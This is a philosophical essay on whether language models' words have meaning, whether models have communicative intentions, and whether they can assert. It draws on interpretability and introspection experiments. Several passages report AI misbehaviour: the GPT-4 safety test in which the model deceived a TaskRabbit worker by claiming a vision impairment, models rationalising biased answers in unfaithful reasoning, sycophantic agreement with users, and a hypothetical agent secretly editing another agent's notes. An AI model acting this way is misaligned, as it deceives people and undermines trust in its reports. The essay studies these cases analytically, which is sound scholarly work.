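In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from the form of language can't learn its meaning. People sometimes argue similarly that a model's words don't refer to anything. But Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller mainly considered what a model can learn, not directly whether its output could be meaningful.

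Their own reply is that a model's training text is more than bare form, because it consists of words people have already used to refer to things. A model may come across "Peano" only in text, but so did their student Luke, and he didn't have to know the name's history to refer to Peano.

In his best-known argument for this sort of externalism, Hilary Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid people call "water" looks and tastes like ours but isn't H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to the other liquid on Twin Earth, so the speakers' beliefs don't determine what it refers to.

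Twin Earth suggests a reply to one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald had compared models to photocopiers, whose copies of a book are meaningful although the machine intends nothing, and argued that a model's output is sensitive to whether people could understand it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask us to imagine that the writers of the training text had spoken English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns in the text were the same, the model would have the same parameters and outputs. This suggests that a model responds to the patterns and not directly to the meanings. But an externalist would still expect the two models' words to mean different things, just as "water" does on the two planets. The example shows that a model's inner workings don't determine what its words mean, but the words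 could still have meanings.

Saul Kripke, who did more than anyone to establish this view of names, still thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she doesn't have that intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very demanding, because young children refer to things without being able to explain what reference is. They don't claim to know whether a model can have such an undemanding intention.

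Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a general intention to speak as one's community does can't determine which of the two words "bat" a speaker is using, because the community uses both. They also argue that even undemanding deference depends on having the right concepts. In their version of the story, Lucy acquires a concept of Peano by reading a webpage, and this concept leads her to utter the name. If she later called an aardvark "Peano", a different concept would explain that use. They deny that models have such concepts.

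The first objection is fair, but it is the problem of ambiguity again. The second seems to go further than Kripke's example requires. Kripke needed the intention to distinguish a person who continues an old use of a name from one who starts a new use. The aardvark's owner did something to start a new use, but a chatbot does nothing like that when it outputs "Napoleon" in answer to a question about Waterloo. Stone and Stojnić don't think we need the intention to explain the aardvark case either. They think the owner coined a new word with the same spelling, which would explain why we can't use the name once for both the emperor and the aardvark in "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath."

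Steffen Koch proposes that a model's design can replace the intention that Kripke requires. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, quotes Koch's argument that engineers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training texts do, so the names keep their reference. Green objects that a text-only model can't describe a beach ball in front of it as red, and that Koch doesn't credit models with the sophistication needed for apologies or warnings. "In just the same way" is too strong, but Koch's argument requires only that the words refer to the same things. The word "red" still refers to red when a person blind from birth uses it, even though she can't describe a beach ball's colour by looking at it either.

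Neither a chatbot nor a parrot that repeats "Madrid is the capital of Spain" starts a new use of the name, so an unbroken history of use can't be all that reference requires. But the parrot would make the same sounds if someone asked about Portugal, whereas a chatbot would output "Lisbon". Reference may also require some ability to draw inferences from a word, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't expect this to be a special difficulty for models, because connections between words are exactly what models learn.

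A name's history is less help when a chatbot has made the name up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure and describe him. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. They thought that the name plausibly referred to Robespierre and that GPT-4 must therefore have intended it to. Stone and Stojnić reject that inference. They imagine a friend who produces a similar text while trying to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, but gets the facts wrong. They hold that the text is still about Robespierre. This is doubtful, because the friend could reasonably explain that Starlight was meant to be Barras and correct the description. But if the writer has no intentions, as we are assuming of GPT-4, it is more plausible that the description determines whom the name refers to.

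### Consumers, lineages and phatic acts

Grindrod thinks discussions of language models should start from theories of what gives words their meaning, because speakers can rely on a language that already exists. He thinks many instead start from the wrong kind of theory, asking whether a model's internal states are about the world in the way that thoughts are.

One of the theories Grindrod uses comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Evans held that each name belongs to a naming practice, which includes a body of information that people associate with the name's bearer. "Producers" deal with the bearer directly and can add to this information, while "consumers" only pick up the name and the information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are consumers of every name they output, because they have absorbed a lot of the associated information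 and can rephrase it and answer questions about it. On this view, a model can use "Madrid" to refer to a city it has never encountered, but its ability to do so depends on people who have been there.

But Evans also required a speaker to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this condition, noting that Evans wanted it mainly to deal with names that belong to more than one practice. Grindrod's version therefore needs another way to tell which Aristotle a sentence is about.

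The other theory Grindrod uses is Ruth Millikan's, which explains the meaning of words by what they have done in the past, somewhat as biologists explain what hearts are for. People keep using a word or a grammatical form because it has had useful effects for speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for example, survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. A particular sentence can have this function even if it fails to perform it, and its speaker needn't have any special mental state. An ant that traces a word does so by coincidence, so the word's function doesn't help explain the trace. Grindrod argues that a model outputs a word partly because training has made it sensitive to the reasons people used that word before. He contrasts this with a program that only looks up which word most often follows the last one. But that program's output also depends on how people have used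 words, so the difference may be one of degree.

Green thinks there is a simpler way than any of these theories to show that a model's words have meaning. He argues that models perform what Austin called phatic acts, because they output words of a language in accordance with its grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", a Swahili sentence about a dog barking, with some sense of which word is the noun and which is the verb but no idea what they mean. He thinks the words would still have their usual meaning, since a person can say something true without knowing what he is saying. Dust that settled in the shape of the same sentence wouldn't contain any words, because grammar played no part in producing the shape. Models have considerable grammatical ability, so their output does contain words.

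Green is right, against *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, that the absence of communicative intentions behind a text doesn't directly imply that the text has no linguistic meaning. But his argument doesn't show that such a text expresses a proposition. If he recites the Swahili sentence without a particular dog in mind, his words have a meaning, but it isn't clear which dog would have to be barking for them to be true.

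### Who was wearing the glasses?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a witness statement. According to the statement, Sita put on her red glasses before she saw Maya. The chatbot outputs "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." The summary is accurate if "she" refers to Sita, but not if it refers to Maya.

The history of the word "she" doesn't determine which woman a particular use refers to, because people have used the word for countless women. For the same reason, Koch's argument that a model's design preserves the reference of names doesn't help here. Millikan's theory as it stands doesn't help either, since "she" presumably has the same function whichever woman it refers to.

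Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar problem with "Kim won't eat the kiwi," where "kiwi" could be the fruit or the bird. They suggest looking at the surrounding text, the model's internal representation, or whether the model gives a high probability to the names of other birds. We could also check how probable the model makes "Sita" in place of "she". With a human writer, clues like these are evidence of what the writer meant, but if the model doesn't mean anything, we still need to know what they are evidence of.

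Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events can help determine what a word referred to. If the chatbot's next sentence is "Without them, she would never have recognised Maya," then the earlier "she" referred to Sita all along. But if the summary stops after the second sentence, there may be no later event to settle who "she" was.

Green accepts that there is sometimes no answer to the question of whom a name refers to. If "Aristotle" appears in a model's output next to the doctrine of the four causes, it probably refers to the philosopher, and next to Jackie Onassis it probably refers to the shipping magnate, but in other contexts the name may be ambiguous. He adds that it may often be enough for human readers to fill in what the context leaves open. That is a sensible way to use a chatbot, but readers may fill in different things. The user, who has read the statement,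 will choose Sita, while a colleague who sees only the summary will probably choose Maya. If readers fix the content, the same summary is accurate for one of them and inaccurate for the other.

Stone and Stojnić have the most to say about pronouns. As with Phil and Stanley, the connection between the two sentences matters. If the second sentence explains how Sita managed to see Maya, "she" presumably refers to Sita, and if it describes what Sita saw, "she" refers to Maya. The process that produced the chatbot's sentence would have to settle which connection it is. Grindrod cites a 2019 finding by Ian Tenney and colleagues that BERT's representations contain information about which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. So the chatbot's internal state might link "she" to Sita when it outputs the word, much as a speaker's mental lexicon might select one "bat" over the other. Or it might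 favour Sita without excluding Maya. In that case, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would be right that this output doesn't express a single proposition.

Stone and Stojnić object that such worries lead to useless advice. If only the speaker's intention could give pronouns a reference, designers should stop chatbots from using them. But ChatGPT's excuse to Guinzburg for not mentioning certain references was that it "never saw them", and repeating the references in full would have made the excuse longer and no less misleading. That is a fair point about pronouns whose reference is clear. In the summary, "Sita was wearing her red glasses" would be an improvement whether a model or a person had written it. But we could ask a person which woman she had meant, and her answer could report something that was already settled.

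### A proposition without a speaker

The Madrid sentence is much easier, because its words have familiar histories and the context leaves little open. If any of these accounts is right about it, Claude's output expresses the true proposition that Madrid is the capital of Spain, although we are assuming Claude doesn't mean it. We could call this "saying" in the thin sense in which a sentence says something. Stone and Stojnić claim no more than this for chatbots, and Green leaves open whether models can perform Austin's full locutionary act.

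Grice could accept that the words on the screen are a true English sentence and deny only that Claude has said that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

Grice thought that saying and implying both require a speaker who means something. The claim that models can say things but can't imply them is therefore compatible with his theory only if "say" has the thin sense. Suppose the driver who is low on petrol asks a chatbot and gets the same reply about a station around the corner. The sentence can be true, and he will infer that the station is open, but a chatbot without intentions hasn't implicated this.

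Even in the thin sense, the division between saying and implying isn't sharp. Green's example is "The metal is not warm enough," which may be about keeping a plate of food warm or about working iron. People use the speaker's purposes to decide which, just as they do to work out an implicature. If a chatbot can't imply anything because it has no purposes, this sentence may fail to express a complete proposition when a chatbot produces it, for the same reason. Often the user's purposes will settle which is meant, for example if he has just asked how to forge a horseshoe.

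Leighton holds that whether a model has said something depends on the framework one chooses. That is true of the word "say", which Grice, Austin and their successors use for different things. But the theories also differ on whether "she" in the chatbot's summary refers to Sita, and choosing a definition of "say" doesn't settle that.

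## Do language models have communicative intentions?

The dispute about who "she" refers to in a chatbot's summary started from the assumption that chatbots have no communicative intentions. Many philosophers accept this assumption because of how engineers build and train chatbots, while others reject it because of how chatbots behave. Researchers can now also look inside some models for states that serve some of the functions of an intention.

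### What to look for

Suppose Claude had a communicative intention when it output "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Before the words appeared, some internal state would have represented what they were going to convey. This state would be about Madrid, not just a string of letters, so it could also have led to a sentence in Spanish. It would also guide the choice of words, so if engineers replaced it with a state that represented Lisbon as the capital of Spain, the output should name Lisbon instead.

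Hattiangadi and Schoubye think an implicit intention requires little more than this. They define an explicit intention as a thought that is made up of concepts and that its owner could put into words, so nobody can explicitly intend to communicate something without having the concept of communication. An implicit intention is only a connection between an inner representation and behaviour, like the one between Sita's thought about the animal and her uttering "bat".

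This is a very weak demand. Galen Strawson's imaginary As meet it, because their thoughts explain the sentences they utter, although they have never tried to tell anyone anything. Such a connection between thought and sentence may be enough to settle which of the words spelled "bat" somebody has used, but it is odd to call it an intention. Intentions also work as goals. For example, a teacher who intends to tell her class that Madrid is the capital will repeat herself if a passing lorry drowns her out.

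Grice also required that the teacher aim to affect her pupils' beliefs, and to do so by getting them to recognise that aim. A chatbot could have a goal unrelated to anyone's beliefs, such as producing an answer that people will rate highly. Or it could aim to give the user a true belief without intending the user to recognise that aim.

### Fragments, vectors and prediction

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models don't even have implicit intentions. They first point out that software cuts text into model tokens before a model receives it, and that these tokens often don't line up with meaningful parts of words. For example, Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that OpenAI's GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that information about which units have meaning is lost before the model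 processes the text.

But cutting up the text loses no information, since joining the pieces restores the text. People don't receive ready-made words either. Stone and Stojnić point out that "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same, so a hearer has to work out where the words begin. A model also has to recover the meaningful units by further processing, and the cutting doesn't show that models fail to do so.

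Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that "bat" always gets the same vector, but they overlook that, as Grindrod explained, this vector is only a starting point. This matters because an implicit intention is supposed to be whatever state leads to the output, and the model computes its next output from later vectors, which reflect the surrounding words. The objection does fit an older kind of program, which Millière and Buckner say gave "bank" the same vector whether it meant a riverside or a financial institution.

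Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models are trained from start to finish to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs they have are about which tokens go together, and any intention they have is to predict the next one. This describes a chatbot's later training poorly, because engineers then adjust the model so that its own answers score higher. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, suggests that this training may give models implicit goals, such as following instructions. The inference is doubtful even for the earlier training, because what a process selects for can differ from what its products aim at. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people speak with other aims, such as teaching a student the capital of Spain.

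Their last argument is that a model's answers depend partly on chance. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the system picks each token, and a model may output a true answer on one run and a false one on the next. Sita can choose her words freely too, but all her options express the same belief. Randomness can't be the whole problem, because engineers can switch it off, and nobody thinks that doing so would give a model intentions. It also makes little difference when the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer, as it presumably does with Madrid. But when the answers do vary between runs, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a point, because it is hard to believe that the model already intended to convey one of them before it output the first word.

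### From Dallas to Austin

Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast a model with a person by imagining someone asking Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that this station is near the university, and these beliefs lead to her answer. They say a model has no memories about Jackson Heights, only stored information about which sequences of tokens are likely.

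That claim is partly empirical, and an experiment at Anthropic tested something close to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model supplied "Austin". To see how, they trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of the model. This network has 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

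They then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". So between the question and the answer, the model had internal features that corresponded to a particular U.S. state, and changing them changed the answer as we would expect if they represented that state.

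This looks much like Sita's train of thought. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the Texas features represent only patterns among tokens, and that a model trained on text in their imaginary language English* would have exactly the same features. But they would then have to give up the claim that the model's *processing* is nothing like Sita's. That would leave the general problem of what makes any inner state, in a brain or a model, about Texas.

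The experiment has limits. The model also used a shortcut alongside the two-step route, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful case, they found something that works like a belief guiding an answer, but they weren't looking for an aim to inform anybody.

### Scores and commitments

Stone and Stojnić focus on the goal of a speaker with a communicative intention, which is to express a certain proposition. A reward model scores texts, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour those that express that proposition. In a case like one of theirs, a user asks whether the capital of Spain is Madrid or Barcelona and adds, "I think it's Barcelona." A chatbot trained to be agreeable might output "Yes, it's Madrid." The "yes" appears because raters like agreement, even though the rest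 of the sentence contradicts what the user said. The scores also reflect the preferences of a large group of paid raters, not this user's beliefs.

Examiners, like reward models, score texts. A pupil might learn that "arguably" earns marks and start putting it everywhere, but she still means most of what she writes. The reward model is normally used during training, not when the finished chatbot answers somebody, so facts about what it scored are only indirect evidence about the states that now produce the chatbot's answers. Stone and Stojnić have shown that the training doesn't guarantee communicative intentions, which is a good reason not to assume them but doesn't prove that there are none.

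Stone and Stojnić also argue from the work of philosophers such as Michael Bratman, who distinguish intending something from merely preferring it. Someone who intends to take the 16:10 train stops comparing trains. She may even miss a better one, because she now considers only options that fit her plan. Reinforcement learning trains a chatbot to make choices that get close to the highest available score, and Stone and Stojnić doubt that this involves any commitment to a particular outcome.

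Communicative intentions are often so brief that a speaker doesn't need lasting commitments to have them. A driver who flashes her lights as a signal forms her intention, acts on it and forgets it within a few seconds. She only has to stay committed long enough to choose the signal and give it. A chatbot could in principle stay committed for the length of a sentence, but it would take experiments to find out whether it does.

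Millière and Buckner add that communicative intentions are fairly determinate and stable, fit the speaker's other beliefs and aims, and are often nested. For example, a professor may want to explain an objection to utilitarianism as part of a larger aim to teach her students philosophy. In contrast, a model will tend to output facts about birds when prompted to respond as a bird scientist, but may output that birds are robots when prompted to respond as a conspiracy theorist. The driver's example shows that lasting stability isn't necessary. But she flashes her lights because she believes that the other driver's are off, and it is much harder to say what a model believes about birds if the prompt can so easily change what it outputs about them. An actor can play both parts too, but we can ask him what he believes when he isn't acting.

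Millière and Buckner also discuss the sentence "She left the company in a strong position," which might describe the company or the woman who left it. If a model outputs this sentence, they doubt that there is a fact about which the model meant. The Dallas experiment suggests a test. Researchers could look for one state in the model that represents the company as strong and another that represents the woman as strong, then see whether changing one into the other changes how the paragraph continues. If it does, there would be some basis for choosing between the two readings. If they found no such difference, the doubt would be justified.

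### If it acts like a speaker

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from how language models behave rather than how they work. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), in a passage that Stone and Stojnić quote, they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". People who use it find that it answers questions and makes suggestions. Describing it this way suggests that it also has beliefs and desires, since someone who answers a question normally believes the answer and wants to give it. Cappelen and Dever think people rely on these descriptions so successfully that philosophers should be very cautious about rejecting them.

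This resembles a view that the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended for decades. Roughly, he held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent. For example, people predict a chess program's moves by asking what it would do if it wanted to win.

Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would consist in. Dennett's followers might answer that these intentions are just the patterns that let us predict ChatGPT's behavior by attributing intentions to it. But which predictions require *communicative* intentions? The hypothesis that Claude wants the user to know the capital of Spain and the hypothesis that it wants to output what people rate highly both predict that it will output "Madrid".

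The two hypotheses predict different behavior when a user challenges a correct answer. A speaker who wants you to have a true belief will stand by the answer, or at least explain it again. Piwek reports challenging two chatbots in 2024 about the product of two large numbers. Google's Gemini always output that the user was right, even when he clearly wasn't, and ChatGPT always output that it would recompute the result. Piwek concludes that neither behaved like a speaker who cares about what she is contributing. These were a few informal trials on models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots. But they show that the interpretive argument can be tested, and that a chatbot can fail the test even when its first answer was fluent and correct.

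Millière and Buckner describe a case that supports the other side. During a safety test before GPT-4's release, the model was trying to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it output that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then sent him a message claiming to have a vision impairment.

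If the written reasoning guided the message, the model was trying to influence what the worker believed. It may even have met Grice's conditions, since a lie like this works when the hearer thinks the speaker is telling him something. Millière and Buckner object that the human testers' goal wholly determined this "intention". That seems less important than they suggest, since a museum guide whose director orders her to say a gallery is closed still intends visitors to believe it. Their more serious reservation is that this is an anecdote about a system that outsiders couldn't examine.

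It is also unclear whether a model's written reasoning explains what it does next. *What's the Plan?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Miles Turpin and colleagues that when they biased models towards a wrong answer, the models frequently rationalised it in their reasoning. So we can't infer a model's intentions just from its account of them. But the finding also suggests that the wrong answer was in some way settled before the reasoning that supposedly led to it, and that something other than the visible text was guiding what the model wrote.

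### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues looked for states of this sort in a model writing verse. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to write the second line one word at a time and choose a rhyme only at the end.

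They tested whether these features mattered by suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" instead. This changed which word the model was likely to put at the end of the line. The same intervention at other points in the text had no effect. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the other half or their method had missed the planning.

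Later work has found more mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. They then transplanted internal states to test whether the models used that information. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break to produce the rhyme.

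*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans a word only if a representation of that word causes both the word itself and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet it in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them output "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changes the output. With rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

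*What's the Plan?* reports that steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal state, can change the rhyme or the answer to a question in many models. This seems to conflict with Ma and Rui's result, but the two methods may measure different things. Strong steering at the line break can show that a model is able to follow a plan from there, but not that it normally does.

These experiments show that a model can look ahead even though it predicts one token at a time. They are weaker evidence of communicative intentions. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, so the model hadn't settled on one of them as Bratman's traveller settles on a train. Also, planning a rhyme only requires choosing a word. A poet can decide to end on "rabbit" before deciding what to tell anyone, and without intending to tell anyone anything. The steered answers to questions are closer to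 evidence of communicative intentions, because an answer like "whale" is at least part of what the sentence will convey.

### "I didn't mean to say that"

People can usually tell whether they meant to use a word. The quiz contestant who said "rats" could correct himself because he knew he had meant to say "cats". Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's models can do something similar.

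He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation, as if the model had output it. On the next turn, the model typically called the word an accident. In another version, he also inserted a vector representing bread into the model's internal state at a point before the planted word, and the model accepted the word as intentional. The conversation was the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from the earlier internal state. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in some other models.

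The second version matters because, without it, we could explain why the model disowned "bread" by supposing it had only noticed that the word didn't fit the text, as any reader would. Lindsey designed the study around this problem, since a model that outputs "I meant that" may be making it up.

But the earlier state needn't be an intention. It may only make the word "bread" expected, and people can expect to do things they don't intend, as when a nervous speaker knows she is about to stammer. Inserting the vector may have been like making someone think of bread and then playing him a recording of himself saying "bread". He might well accept that he had meant to say it, but he would be wrong. The experiment shows that some models can compare an output with their earlier internal states, which is part of what a speaker does when she corrects a slip. It doesn't show whether the earlier state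 was a goal, and it didn't examine what effect the word would have on an audience.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* studies a related ability, detecting when someone has inserted a concept into a model's internal state. The models detected a moderate share of the insertions and raised no false alarms. This ability appeared only after post-training, the further training that turns a plain language model into a chatbot. If the ability to disown words has the same origin, only chatbots have it.

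### Recognising an intention and having one

On Grice's account, both the speaker and the audience have a part to play, and there is better evidence that models can play the audience's part. In *They Infer What You Meant*, a July preprint, the independent researcher Kwon (2026) studied messages in which people share something they have made, some wanting praise and others criticism. The messages came in pairs that ended with the same words, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only an earlier clause revealed what the sender wanted.

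Kwon trained a simple classifier to identify the sender's intent from the model's internal state just before it replied. The classifier was right every time in six models from four families, even for phrasings that weren't in its training data. A classifier given only which words occurred did no better than chance. When the sender merely implied what he wanted, by mentioning that the birdhouse was a present for his mother or was going into his portfolio, accuracy was between 87% and 95%. A classifier given only the words scored 65% on these messages, so the wording partly revealed the intent.

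The models didn't always act on what they represented. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, left out unwanted feedback in only 65% of its replies to people who wanted praise. When Kwon steered it along a direction associated with the intent, the share rose to 98%. Three of the six models had a clear gap like this, and the others mostly responded as the sender wanted anyway.

All this concerns what the *user* meant. It supplies some of what a speaker needs, since nobody could intend an audience to recognise her intention without some grasp of what recognising an intention is. It also weakens the suggestion, which Stone and Stojnić mention, that chatbots only exploit shallow cues about people's states of mind. But someone can be very good at working out what others mean without saying anything himself.

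For the speaker's part, Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, tested whether a model prefers the words that would help a listener. Their starting point is a room that contains a small red desk, a small yellow desk and a large red chair. To pick out the chair, a considerate speaker says "the chair" and doesn't bother with its colour. A standard theory of such choices makes the probability of using an expression *u* for an object *o* proportional to

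(P(*o* | *u*) / |*u*|)^α

Here P(*o* | *u*) is the chance that a literal-minded listener who hears *u* will pick *o*, |*u*| is the length of the expression, and α measures how strongly the speaker prefers the better options. "The chair" and "the red chair" both identify the chair with certainty, but the second mentions two attributes instead of one. So if α is 1, the ideal speaker is twice as likely to choose "the chair".

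Jian and Siddharth compared these probabilities with those of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in 2,940 games with seven pieces of furniture each. Within a game, the model's ranking of the expressions partly agreed with the ideal speaker's. The average rank correlation was 0.61 or 0.74, depending on how they calculated which pieces each expression literally fits. But the model tended to favour full literal descriptions over economical ones, and they found no clear evidence that it was a good pragmatic speaker. The result is weak evidence about much larger models two years later. It also isn't a direct test of intentions, because long-winded people intend to communicate just as concise people do. And a model could match the formula perfectly by learning which descriptions people use, without representing a listener.

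### A language model, a chatbot and an agent

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a classroom scene, the model will continue it better if it represents the teacher as trying to inform her pupils. Kwon found that two such models carried information about whether a sender wanted praise or criticism. But representing an intention is different from having one. A novelist who writes a scene in which a teacher names the capital of Spain represents the teacher's intention, but doesn't tell anyone what the capital is by doing so. The model would continue a conspiracy theorist's monologue just as readily, and there is no evidence that it has an aim of its own in either case. It may have states that meet Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition of an implicit intention, but the As have such states too.

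The case for communicative intentions is stronger for a chatbot. Its training has made it output answers fairly consistently, and the Dallas experiment shows that a state corresponding to a fact can guide the answer. So it is sometimes reasonable to attribute to it a goal with content, such as answering that the capital is Austin. That is more than an intentionalist would need to choose between two words spelled "bat", but it doesn't meet Grice's requirements. Nobody has shown that Claude outputs the Madrid sentence *in order to* make the user believe it, and most of the same behaviour fits the rival explanation that training has made it produce the kind of answer people approve of.

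An agent is a system that runs a language model repeatedly, with tools and stored notes, to carry out a task. Some agents now work for hours and send messages to other agents. An agent's plan can persist because it is in the notes, which the model rereads at each step. People keep commitments in the same way when they write lists. This bears directly on Millière and Buckner's statement, from January 2024, that models lack the capacity for long-term planning.

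Stone and Stojnić argue that extra text from an "agentic" process may constrain a model's choices but doesn't make it any better at recognising what the user needs to know. They think the same reward model still accounts for the system's preferences, and the extra machinery only makes those preferences harder to see. That is a fair warning against treating every written plan as an intention. But Bratman thought the role of intentions was to constrain later choices, so it is strange to count the constraints as irrelevant.

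Imagine two agents working on a piece of software. The first moves a file and writes in its notes that the second doesn't know this and will look in the wrong folder. It sends the message "The file is now in the archive folder." When the second agent looks in the old folder anyway, the first sends the message again with the full path, and stops once the second finds the file. If the notes really guide the messages, the first agent has a goal about what another agent will take to be true, chooses words to achieve it, and revises them when they fail. Anyone who denies that this is an intention to inform would need to name something else that is missing, such as consciousness, which Grice's definition doesn't mention.

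Even this agent may not meet the clauses about recognition. Suppose it could also secretly change the folder name in the second agent's notes. If it treats this as just another way to get the same result, it aims to influence what the second agent believes, but does not aim for the second agent to recognise that intention. It would be like the man who leaves the handkerchief for the detective to find. If it prefers to send a message because the second agent has reason to trust what a colleague tells it, and it signs the message for that purpose, it is much closer to telling the second agent something.

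Researchers could run that test. They could also reverse Kwon's method and examine what a model represents about its reader just before it answers. One reader might know that Madrid is the capital and only want confirmation, while another believes it is Barcelona. If a state that represents the reader's belief shapes the answer, and changing only that state makes the model correct a reader who needs no correction, this would be good evidence of an aim directed at the audience. If researchers can read the state but it has no effect on the answer, as with the coming rhyme in most of Ma and Rui's models, the case for a communicative intention would be weaker than the chatbot's conversation suggests.

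## Can a language model assert?

A user asks Claude for the capital of Spain, and it answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain." She then asks for a short story about a muddled tourist, which includes the line "Barcelona is the capital of Spain." She would have complained if the first answer had been false, but she doesn't complain about the false line in the story. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, count contrasts like this in favour of the view that chatbots assert things. People who worry that chatbots "hallucinate", or present falsehoods as facts, already assume that chatbots present some sentences as facts but not others.

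The contrast could come from the readers, though. People complain about a false entry in an encyclopedia but not about a false sentence in a novel, yet nobody thinks that either book asserts anything. The encyclopedia's authors make the assertions in it. To decide whether a chatbot is more like an author or a book, we need to know what asserting a proposition requires beyond expressing it.

### What an assertion adds

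One answer is that someone who asserts something expresses a belief. The best evidence for this is a puzzle that the British philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since people often don't know that it is raining, but it would be absurd to assert it. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts that it is raining represents herself as believing it, and this speaker then denies that she does.

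An asserter needn't believe what she asserts, since liars make assertions too. But Williams and Bayne think it plausible that she must at least be able to believe or disbelieve it. The philosopher Bernard Williams, writing about a machine in 1973, tied assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe".

Whether this account needs a Gricean intention depends on what it takes to express a belief. For Bach and Harnish, a speaker expresses a belief if she intends her audience to take her utterance as a reason to think she has it, and to recognise this intention. If they are right, there is little evidence that chatbots assert, because there is little evidence that they have communicative intentions. Devitt holds that people can express thoughts without addressing anybody. On his view, a chatbot might need only a belief that leads to its words. There is some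 evidence that language models have states that work a little like beliefs. Williams and Bayne cite a 2024 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found directions in the internal states of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the states along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

Robert Brandom and others think that an asserter undertakes a commitment. In Piwek's example, someone who asserts that it is raining isn't allowed to then assert that it isn't, and others may challenge her to justify her claim, which she might do by pointing to the wet tiles. Undertaking such a commitment doesn't require a Gricean intention. A speaker could do it by uttering certain words in certain circumstances, as a poker player checks by saying "check".

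Williams and Bayne observe that advanced chatbots defend and explain their outputs, avoid blatantly contradicting them, and retract them when someone shows they are unsupported, all to an impressive degree. But when Piwek told ChatGPT in July 2024 that he did not have two apples and was giving one away, then asked how many he had, it answered correctly only about three times in five. That result is weak evidence about current models. A more lasting difficulty is that a chatbot can behave like a committed speaker without being committed. A teacher who learns that she told her classes the wrong capital ought to correct it with all of them. A chatbot that retracts a false answer to one user may go on giving the same answer to thousands of others, and nothing in the first conversation gives it any obligation to them.

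Another account defines assertion by a rule. In Timothy Williamson's influential version, published in 2000, the rule is that one must assert only what one knows. Others think the rule requires only truth, belief or good evidence. On all these versions, an utterance is an assertion only if the rule applies to it, much as a move is a chess move only if the rules of chess are in force. A speaker can break the rule and still be asserting, so a chatbot's false answers don't show that it can't assert. The definition also doesn't mention an intention towards an audience. But the account needs some explanation of how the rule comes to apply to a speaker, and if she must understand the rule or intend to be bound by it, assertion again depends on her intentions.

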